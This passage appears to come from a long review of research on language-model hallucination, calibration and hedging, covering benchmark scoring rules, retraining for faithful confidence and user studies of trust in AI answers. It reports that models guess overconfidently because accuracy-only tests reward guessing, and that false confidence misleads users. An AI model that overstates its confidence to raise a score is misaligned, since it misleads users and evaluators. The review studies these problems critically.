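| 3 | 75% sure | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −7.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on whether errors are penalized. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks two points higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would put the newer one ahead.

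Kalai and colleagues recommend that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when it is high. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*, reports a trial of this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On the ordinary test, the remedy cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

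Without the remedy, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have beaten them. They were told the rule but still overestimated their chances of being right, which suggests that an instruction cannot remove the tendency to guess.

None of this shows that test scores caused the tendency. Showing that would require comparing two models trained alike except for the scoring rule, and the case study only questioned finished models. The causal claim rests on the plausible premise that developers choose data and methods by their effect on benchmark scores. The argument also explains why assistants seldom decline to answer better than it explains why they seldom hedge. A lenient grader might accept "probably 1502" as readily as "1502". Leaving out "probably"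 would then not raise the score, so the pressure to leave it out would have to come from somewhere else, such as the raters.

Changing the tests would not change what raters prefer. DeVilling cites research in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, but people found them less helpful. A company that wants both has to decide how much of the helpfulness its customers perceive it will give up for truthfulness.

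### What retraining can change

Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' general bias against hedging. They recorded each model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference between the two sets, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The corrected models gave hedged answers more credit, but selectively. They scored plain statements higher where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged statements higher where they had ranked the wrong answer first. The models evidently contained some information about when they were likely to be wrong, which the bias had hidden. It remains unclear whether an assistant trained on the corrected scores would hedge in the right places.

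*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to retrain assistants themselves. "Faithful" means, as it did for Yona and colleagues, that the confidence a model expresses matches how consistently it answers. Liu and colleagues trained four small open models, three sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama 3.1, on 2,000 questions from PopQA.

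The method begins as ordinary reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question and gives each sentence a confidence score. The training program mainly rewards answers whose scores match the model's consistency, with smaller rewards for correctness and proper format, and compares each answer with the average of its group.

The metacognitive part asks the model to judge itself. After writing an answer, it predicts what share of its sentences carry a faithful confidence score. The program compares this prediction with the actual share:

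$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If an answer is already more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies that part of its advantage by $1 + Z$, where $Z$ is higher the more accurately the model judged the answer. Suppose four of an answer's five sentences have faithful scores, a share of 0.8. A model that predicted 0.8 gets a multiplier of 2, and one that predicted 0.3 gets 1.75. Half the training questions were those on which the model rated its own expression of confidence best, and half were those on which it rated it worst.

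Liu and colleagues tested the results on ten sets of questions, using a revised version of Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, on which 1 is perfect. They gave the large commercial models a prompt to help them express uncertainty. The last column gives the Brier score, which measures how far the model's consistency is from its accuracy (lower is better).

| Model | Faithfulness | Right answers | Brier score |
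|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, with the special prompt | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the special prompt | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

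After training, two models with eight billion parameters expressed their confidence more faithfully than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they had much less knowledge. Training on trivia also improved faithfulness in mathematics and other subjects it had not covered. Liu and colleagues found that their models were about equally faithful at every level of confidence, so the high scores can't come from expressing 50% confidence in every answer.

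The contribution of the metacognitive feedback itself is less certain. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, comes from Qwen3-8B, for which ordinary training had failed altogether. Llama improved by 9%, and its Brier score was worse than with ordinary training.

A faithful answer can still be false, because methods that rely on agreement between answers can miss consistent errors, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns. The retrained Llama got 59% of its answers wrong, and its users would get no warning about the errors it makes every time.

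The confidence scores also have to be put into words before an ordinary user would see them as hedges. Liu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rewrite each answer with phrases that matched the scores, and the answers lost almost none of their faithfulness. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those of an earlier hedging method at least 95% of the time on criteria including naturalness and helpfulness. However, both methods hedged, so the judges never had to choose between a well-placed hedge and an unhedged answer, as raters do in preference training.

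## Experiments on how accurate users think the answers are

People rated how natural and helpful Liu and colleagues' rewritten answers were. Those ratings don't show how much the raters believed the answers, because a reader can find an answer natural and helpful and still doubt it. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked 301 people to read answers from three language models and estimate the probability that each was right (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025).

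### How the study worked

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of 14,042 test questions that range from high-school to professional level. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions, usually in about two words.

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured model confidence by rescaling the probabilities of the letters A to D. The trivia questions had no answer options, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". When Tao and colleagues used this method, it did no better than chance with gpt-oss-120b, but it separated right answers from wrong ones well with GPT-4o (AUC 0.781).

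The model then wrote an explanation for its answer. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They never saw the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then picked their own answer, using the model's response and whatever they knew. The researchers left this step out for the trivia questions because people might have looked the answers up.

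Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions that participants couldn't answer unaided. Someone who knows that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania will rate the answer from her own knowledge, so we can learn little from her rating about the effect of the explanation. The MMLU questions were suitable because people without special training had scored only 35% on similar ones in earlier research, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

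The participants' own answers confirm that they had little to add. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM 2's, while the models alone were right 52% and 47% of the time. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, it would have been right 39% of the time, well below the models' average, so they did tend to reject the weaker answers. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time.

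### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares the participants' ratings with the models' own confidence. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUC are better.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, users | AUC, model | AUC, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
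| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Users' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while the models' probabilities did so fairly well. The models contained information that could have warned users about many of the errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

The researchers' printed AUC formula gives no credit for ties, so applying it literally would make the users' scores too low. But they call it the Mann-Whitney statistic, which normally counts a tie as half, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

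The calibration gap varies much more across models than the discrimination gap. It is large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because users gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong. It is only 0.024 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had the widest discrimination gap of the three. The evidence that users believe answers more than the models' own probabilities warrant therefore comes mostly from the two older models.

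Participants who thought they knew a topic were not clearly better at judging the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers. Those who expected to score above 50% on a topic had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, and almost the same calibration error. Feeling knowledgeable therefore seems a poor reason to skip the explanation, as some participants did in *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of how far users trust answers that a model writes from retrieved documents.

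The word "default" needs a qualification, because the prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. A model has little room to express doubt when it must justify an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.3. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary use, where the most likely continuation of an answer is text that supports it, much as people come to think better of an option after choosing it. They also suggest that training on human preferences may play a part, but they tested neither idea.

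### Changing the tone and the length

A second experiment, with 179 new participants, used nine versions of each explanation. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions had only the sentence stating how sure the model was, about nine words long, with no reasons. The researchers assigned the versions without regard to the model's actual confidence, so a participant might see "I am sure" on an answer that was nearly a guess.

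For all three models, users were less confident in "not sure" answers than in "somewhat sure" ones, and most confident in "sure" ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each difference with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. It was over 100 for every comparison.

The doubtful explanations differed in more than tone, though. The researchers got them by asking the model to write why it was not sure, so they often contained weaker arguments too. In one example about two colliding carts, the model began the short doubtful version by writing that it wasn't sure the answer was A and ended by writing that the correct answer was D. Some of the fall in users' confidence may therefore come from the arguments in the explanations.

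Users also rated long explanations higher than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25) and short ones higher than bare sentences (over 100). The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, with a Bayes factor of about four in favor of no difference. The default explanations in the first experiment had done slightly better, probably because they had no randomly assigned tone.

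### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the tone followed the model's confidence $p$. They used a rule with two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

They applied the rule to the ratings they already had. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so if the model had given an answer a probability of 0.70, they kept only the ratings of participants who had read the "somewhat sure" version. Since participants saw the three tones about equally often, this must have discarded roughly two thirds of the ratings.

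In the ratings that remained, users' AUC was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o. This closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o. Calibration error fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111, respectively. On GPT-4o's trivia answers, users ended up better calibrated than the model.

These figures come from a simulation, because no participant used an assistant whose wording tracked its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges more, or they might tire of them. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on fresh data. Averaged over every possible pair of thresholds, GPT-3.5's users still had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with default explanations. But the evidence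 for a better AUC was at least moderate for only about half of those pairs.

Brevity could also explain part of the improvement in calibration, because two thirds of the versions in the second experiment were short and shorter explanations lowered users' confidence. A third experiment, with 81 people, makes this unlikely. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, without deliberately changing their length, and the same filtering gave AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

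When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the matched cases, participants' ratings were better, but their own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate than before. One would expect this from people who can't answer the questions themselves, since a warning that A is doubtful doesn't help them choose between B, C and D. Outside the laboratory, a user could respond to the same warning by searching for the answer or asking someone. The result is therefore weak evidence against hedging, though it does show that a hedge is useful only to someone with another source to consult.

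### How far hard questions explain the overtrust

When UC Irvine (2025) announced the study, it said that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The word "generally" is hard to defend, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high. As a result, questions that a model was unsure about were much more common in the experiments than in the collections they came from.

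| Model | Right, full question set | Right, selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% |

Suppose a user has learned that GPT-4o gets 85% of trivia questions right, and she rates every answer at 85%. She would be perfectly calibrated over the full set of 5,000 questions. On the 336 selected ones she would look 22 points overconfident, but only because she didn't know that someone had picked them for difficulty.

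In a related pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect, people's confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Researchers who use hard questions to study overconfidence will therefore probably find a lot of it.

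This objection is strong for GPT-4o, moderate for GPT-3.5 and very weak for PaLM 2, which did about as badly on the full set of questions as on the selection. PaLM 2's users had the largest calibration error, perhaps because they were thinking of better assistants or of easier questions than those in MMLU. The objection also applies less to the discrimination gap, because AUC does not depend on the proportion of right answers.

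The age of the models matters in a similar way. Developers replaced GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 long ago, and a current model would get far more of these questions right. If users kept giving high ratings, more of those ratings would be deserved, and the calibration gap would shrink even if users had learned nothing. The discrimination gap might not shrink, because Tao and colleagues found that the ordinary wording of GPT-5's answers gave readers no indication of which ones were right.

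Participants also judged the answers from the text alone, without searching or asking follow-up questions. They received a flat payment, so careless ratings did not reduce their pay. The study measures first impressions, which matter most when users never check the answer.

### A newer model and a payment for being right

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a current model. The closest follow-up is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). It used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's entrance examination for engineering colleges. The participants, in five groups of about 25, had finished high school, so they could follow the vocabulary but seldom solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them right,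 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Even with money at stake, no group correctly judged more than about 60% of the answers, where guessing would give 50%. In that respect, the result agrees with the discrimination gap that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

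Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only in part. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, which could easily be chance. On these numbers, the explanations carried some useful information. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against, but the groups were small, so this difference is tentative.

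Participants found the argument for the answer helpful in 83% of cases and the model's full reasoning helpful in only 57%, although a different model wrote the argument after the answer had been produced. If anything, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

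### Why a longer answer is more convincing

Steyvers and colleagues interpret the effect of length as shallow processing, meaning that readers go by simple features of the text, such as its length. The effect would then look like trust in the source, since readers haven't weighed the reasons. But readers might also have followed the longer argument and found it persuasive. The flat AUC doesn't exclude this, because the model had to argue for its answer whether or not the answer was right, and a layperson may find a fluent argument for a wrong answer as good as one for a right one. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it didn't include answers lengthened with empty padding.

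Other experiments confirm that readers want some explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. About 28 participants wrote that they had not followed the assistant's answer when it had no explanation, and one complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete".

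It is less clear whether more words continue to help after that. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems, after planting a false conclusion in seven of the answers. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. The seven faulty answers were spread over three lengths, so each figure depends on two or three problems, and the differences may come from the problems rather than the length of the answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of an assistant's answers and how much they persuaded people, but personalising the answers had added only 21 words, and the design couldn't separate the effect of length from that of personalisation.

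If readers do take a detailed answer as a sign of knowledge, they have some grounds for it, because specific detail is a good sign of knowledge in the people they deal with. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people described pictures and answered quiz questions on the same subjects. Those who got over 90% of a quiz right put about three times as many specific statements into each description as those who got under half. Length was a poor sign of knowledge. There was no evidence that the more knowledgeable wrote more words overall, though people did write slightly more about subjects they had picked as their strengths (9.9 words against 8.8).

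A long explanation from a model usually has both. GPT-3.5's long account of the colliding carts mentions momentum, vector quantities and the difference in mass, and a reader who can't do the physics might reasonably think that whoever wrote it could. The reader couldn't know that the length came from the prompt. The researchers got the short version by asking for as few words as possible and the long one by leaving that request out. The model's grounds for its answer were the same in both.

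In ordinary use, longer answers from models are, if anything, slightly less accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the claims in a model's 100-word biographies were true, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all the models it tested, although these were worked solutions to problems, which users may not read in full.

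The length effect is best understood as a guess about the source that is reasonable with people and that users wrongly carry over to chatbots. This is a kind of trust in testimony on the reductionist account, where belief in a speaker rests on evidence of her competence. It also fits the exploitation argument as the critic restated it. On Klenk's view, it would count as manipulation only if developers or their training methods had favoured long answers for their effect on belief, regardless of the grounds for those answers. Training on preferences may well have favoured them in this way at first, since Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people preferred longer explanations. Developers have since worked against this, as the newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues show.

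## Experiments that change the hedging

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had no other source to consult when an explanation sounded doubtful. Other researchers have given people a second source, or something like it, and varied how the assistant hedges.

### The Marvin game

Zhou and colleagues designed a trivia game in which an imaginary AI agent called Marvin names capital cities. They took the hardest countries from a quiz website, so that players would have to judge Marvin's answers by their wording. For each question, players could rely on Marvin's answer or say they would look it up later.

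In the simplest version, 25 people each went through 106 questions and saw only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", with no city after it. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after strengtheners and plain statements, and about 10% of the time after hedges. The wording must have caused the difference, since players had nothing else to judge by. For the same reason, the figures probably overstate a hedge's effect when a plausible answer follows it. Players also varied widely in how they treated phrases between certainty and doubt.

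The other three versions had 25 new players each and lasted 50 rounds. Players saw Marvin's whole answer, chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero, as would one who looked everything up.

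In the calibrated version, all of Marvin's right answers came with strengtheners and all its wrong ones with hedges. In the early rounds, players relied on answers with strengtheners 94% of the time and on hedged answers 7% of the time. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and about 1%. Overall, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

The 97% is a ceiling, because no real assistant words its answers so helpfully. A player who relied on every strengthener from the real models in Zhou and colleagues' audit would earn an average of 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 points per answer, instead of a full point.

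In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but contained strengtheners, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville." (It is Port Vila.) In the underconfident version, five of the first 20 were right but contained hedges. In both versions, the wording in the last 30 rounds again perfectly matched whether the answers were right.

| Share of right choices | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
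|---|---|---|
| Overconfident version | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident version | 66% | 98% |
| A player who always followed the wording | 75% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version as overreliance. Players relied on 81% of the answers that came with strengtheners, although only 66% of such answers were right, and they relied on the wrong ones 73% of the time. But under the game's scoring, relying on an answer that is 66% likely to be right earns about a third of a point on average, while looking it up earns nothing. A player who couldn't tell the false assurances from the true ones should therefore have relied on all of them. She would have made exactly five bad choices in 20, about as many as the real players made.

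The last 30 rounds provide better evidence of harm. Players could have scored perfectly by relying on confident answers and rejecting hedged ones, but those who had seen five confident errors chose wrongly about one time in seven. They had also become worse at reading hedges, relying on hedged answers 9% of the time compared with 3% in the comparison group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Players who had seen five underconfident answers recovered completely.

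A reductionist about testimony would expect people to trust a speaker less after catching her bluffing, and this is roughly what the players did. Their behavior also bears on the worry that users keep trusting an assistant that is often wrong. The players reduced their reliance once they learned of the errors, and they continued to rely on strengtheners because doing so helped them. Marvin's false confidence did its harm later, when Marvin had good information to give and the players no longer made full use of it.

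The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Each version had only 25 players, and Zhou and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 20% to remove people who weren't trying. This would also have removed anyone who was trying but ignored the wording. The "long-term" harm lasted for 30 questions about capital cities.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a larger experiment in which people could search the web as they normally would. The final sample of 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Three groups also saw responses, with links to sources, from a fictional search assistant. The responses had actually come from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that four of the eight responses were right.

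One group saw the assistant's responses without hedges. In a second group, half the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The responses were otherwise identical across these three groups, and the researchers chose at random which ones to hedge. A fourth group had no assistant.

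| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the assistant's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported using their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) say in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that hedging in this experiment lowered confidence and acceptance "without improving accuracy". That is wrong about the first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by about nine points, a statistically significant difference from the group without hedges. The summary fits the impersonal hedges better, since their four-point gain could have been due to chance.

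Random hedges couldn't show people which responses were wrong, but they could prompt people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged responses and 23% of the others. One participant wrote that when the AI wasn't certain, "I searched on Google".

The hedges also seem to have made people warier of responses without them. In the first-person group, people answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the response had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, both well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. The estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that when an assistant sometimes expresses uncertainty, users check more of its answers, including the unhedged ones.

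More checking improved accuracy here because the assistant was wrong half the time. On the four questions that the assistant got wrong, 65% of people without it found the right answer, compared with 33% of those who saw its unhedged responses. First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost overall by using the assistant, but people still did best without it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording of a hedge matters, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The first-person hedge significantly affected agreement and accuracy and the impersonal one didn't, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure. They did differ in their willingness to use the assistant, which was reduced only by the first-person hedge.

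People also interpreted the two hedges differently. When asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question. The assurance view predicts this difference, because a speaker who says "I'm not sure" withdraws her assurance, whereas one who says that a matter is unclear may still be vouching for her account of the evidence.

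A few participants were suspicious of the hedge itself. One thought it was there to make the system seem more human and thoughtful, and another thought it would "absolve it of responsibility" if the answer was wrong. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal precaution has little reason to check that answer in particular. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, has since included first-person hedges in its guidance for designers as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with their own users.

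### The same hedge in another language

People who learned to interpret hedges from different speakers should interpret them differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, whose speakers hedge at different rates. They gave three models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each language, along with examples meant to make the models express certainty or doubt in their answers.

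Across the five languages, about 15% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o worded strongly were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. These answers were somewhat more reliable than its answers overall, about 22% of which were wrong. But a reader who took "I'm 100% sure" at face value would still be misled about one time in seven. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models were much worse, with 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers wrong, and their accuracy was about the same however they phrased an answer. All three models are now old, and their error rates matter less than how people interpreted the wording.

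GPT-4o largely followed each language's customs. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were hedges, and in Mandarin 80% were strengtheners. Rathi and colleagues then recruited bilingual speakers for a version of the Marvin game in which they saw the opening of a reply and decided whether to rely on it. The same people were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer when the hedge was in Japanese than when it was in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this cancels out the protection from overconfidence that the extra hedges might have given Japanese users.

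The bilingual speakers may have been reasoning well. Suppose that English speakers hedge 10% of the time when they are right and 70% of the time when they are wrong. A listener who was 70% sure that a speaker was right should be only 25% sure after hearing a hedge. If Japanese speakers hedge 60% of the time when they are right and 90% when they are wrong, the same listener should still be about 61% sure, because a hedge is weaker evidence of error when speakers often hedge even when they are right.

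The speakers learned these customs from people, though, and applied them to a machine. Their trust in an answer changed with the language, although GPT-4o was about as accurate in Japanese (77%) as in English (81%). The result supports the exploitation argument's premise that users interpret a chatbot's tone as they would a person's. It doesn't show that anyone gains by exploiting this habit. Part of the difference in trust may also come from translation, since a Japanese phrase can be milder than its English counterpart.

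Rathi and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help in the style of a language model. Medium expressed uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than either high or low uncertainty, whether or not the help was accurate. Guessing words from clues is uncertain, so moderately confident advice may have sounded right for the game.

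If the result holds more widely, however, hedging doesn't always reduce trust. People often believe a speaker who admits some doubt more readily than one who claims to have none, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could add hedges to false claims to make them more persuasive. A developer who tuned an assistant's wording only to increase trust might choose a modest tone over a certain one. On the carelessness view, this would be no improvement, because the modest tone would be no more connected to the assistant's grounds for its claims than the certain one was.

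### Who decides where the hedges go

In a September 2026 study, Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when an AI hedges its correct answers and when it hedges its wrong ones. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a human player sees a target pattern of four blocks and an AI player has 24 pieces, many of them alike. The human describes a piece ("the pink spiral") and says where it goes. The AI picks one and reports what it has done, but the human can't see the board. In the original games, the AI often just repeated the human's vague description, so the human couldn't notice a mistake.

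The researchers had 210 people in Britain read these exchanges from the human player's side. For each move, participants estimated how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece, rated how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move. Each of five groups of about 42 people saw a different version of the AI's messages or of the board. The AI was right on only 36% of the moves.

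| What the group saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 | 43 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 | 56 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 59 | 67 |
| Description, plus hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 | 54 |
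| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 | 68 |

The last column combines the two acceptance rates, counting accepting a right move or refusing a wrong one as a good decision. With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description alone removed about half of the excess, though the AI sounded just as confident. People could compare "a blue spiral" with what they had asked for, so they had a reason to object and didn't need to go by the tone.

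Adding hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, to 36%. The evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.049) than for the effect of the description. The researchers acknowledge that they had to cheat by looking up which moves were wrong, then hedging about half of those and none of the right ones. People who saw these messages judged moves about as well as people who could see the board.

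An assistant in use has no answer key, so Poelitz and colleagues also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how it would divide its belief among the pieces, and added a hedge whenever the belief was spread widely enough. This rule hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedging at random would have done almost as well. On the moves in this study, the model's stated belief had an AUC of 0.5, which means it was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

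Poelitz and colleagues write that hedges of this kind "can do more harm than good". Where such a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, a large effect but one based on only 13 moves. The proper comparison is with people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. The group with the model's own hedges accepted 18 points fewer right moves (p = 0.09) and was 11.5 points worse at telling right moves from wrong ones (p = 0.14). Neither difference is statistically significant, nor is the small fall in accepted wrong moves. The study reliably shows that the model's hedges worked less well than hedges placed with the answer key, but it gives no good evidence that the model's hedges helped and only weak evidence that they did harm.

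Random or nearly random hedges do much more harm when the assistant is usually right than when it is usually wrong. By the table's figures, the model's own hedges led to about two fewer good decisions per 100. If the AI had been right on 80% of its moves and people had accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates, the loss would have been about 13 per 100, because most of the moves people refused would then have been good.

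The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because the model was often confident in its mistakes. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the intended one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's uncertainty barely increased. It often shifted most of the probability to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. Even wording that matched the model's confidence perfectly would not have hedged these errors.

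### Labels and percentages

A developer can also show confidence in the interface without changing the answer's wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran the largest of these experiments. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 American users of AI one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence about the evidence, or none of these.

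The confidence indicators made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. This gap didn't depend significantly on whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence indicator raised belief in a wrong dose about as much as in a correct one. Even low-confidence answers were rated above the middle of the scale on average, though "30%" should mean that an answer is probably wrong.

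Once people learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended overwhelmingly on its correctness, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Trust fell slightly further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. This is in line with the Marvin game, where confident errors did more lasting damage than needless doubts.

Wording affected people a lot in the Marvin game but little here. Marvin's players saw dozens of phrases from the same speaker and could compare them, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw one answer from a chatbot they had never used. A single "low confidence" label means little to someone who doesn't know how often the chatbot uses it. Warren and colleagues' participants also had an answer to read, and no decision to make or money to lose. The experiment measured first impressions, and a label might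 affect users more once they have seen the same one prove right and wrong many times.

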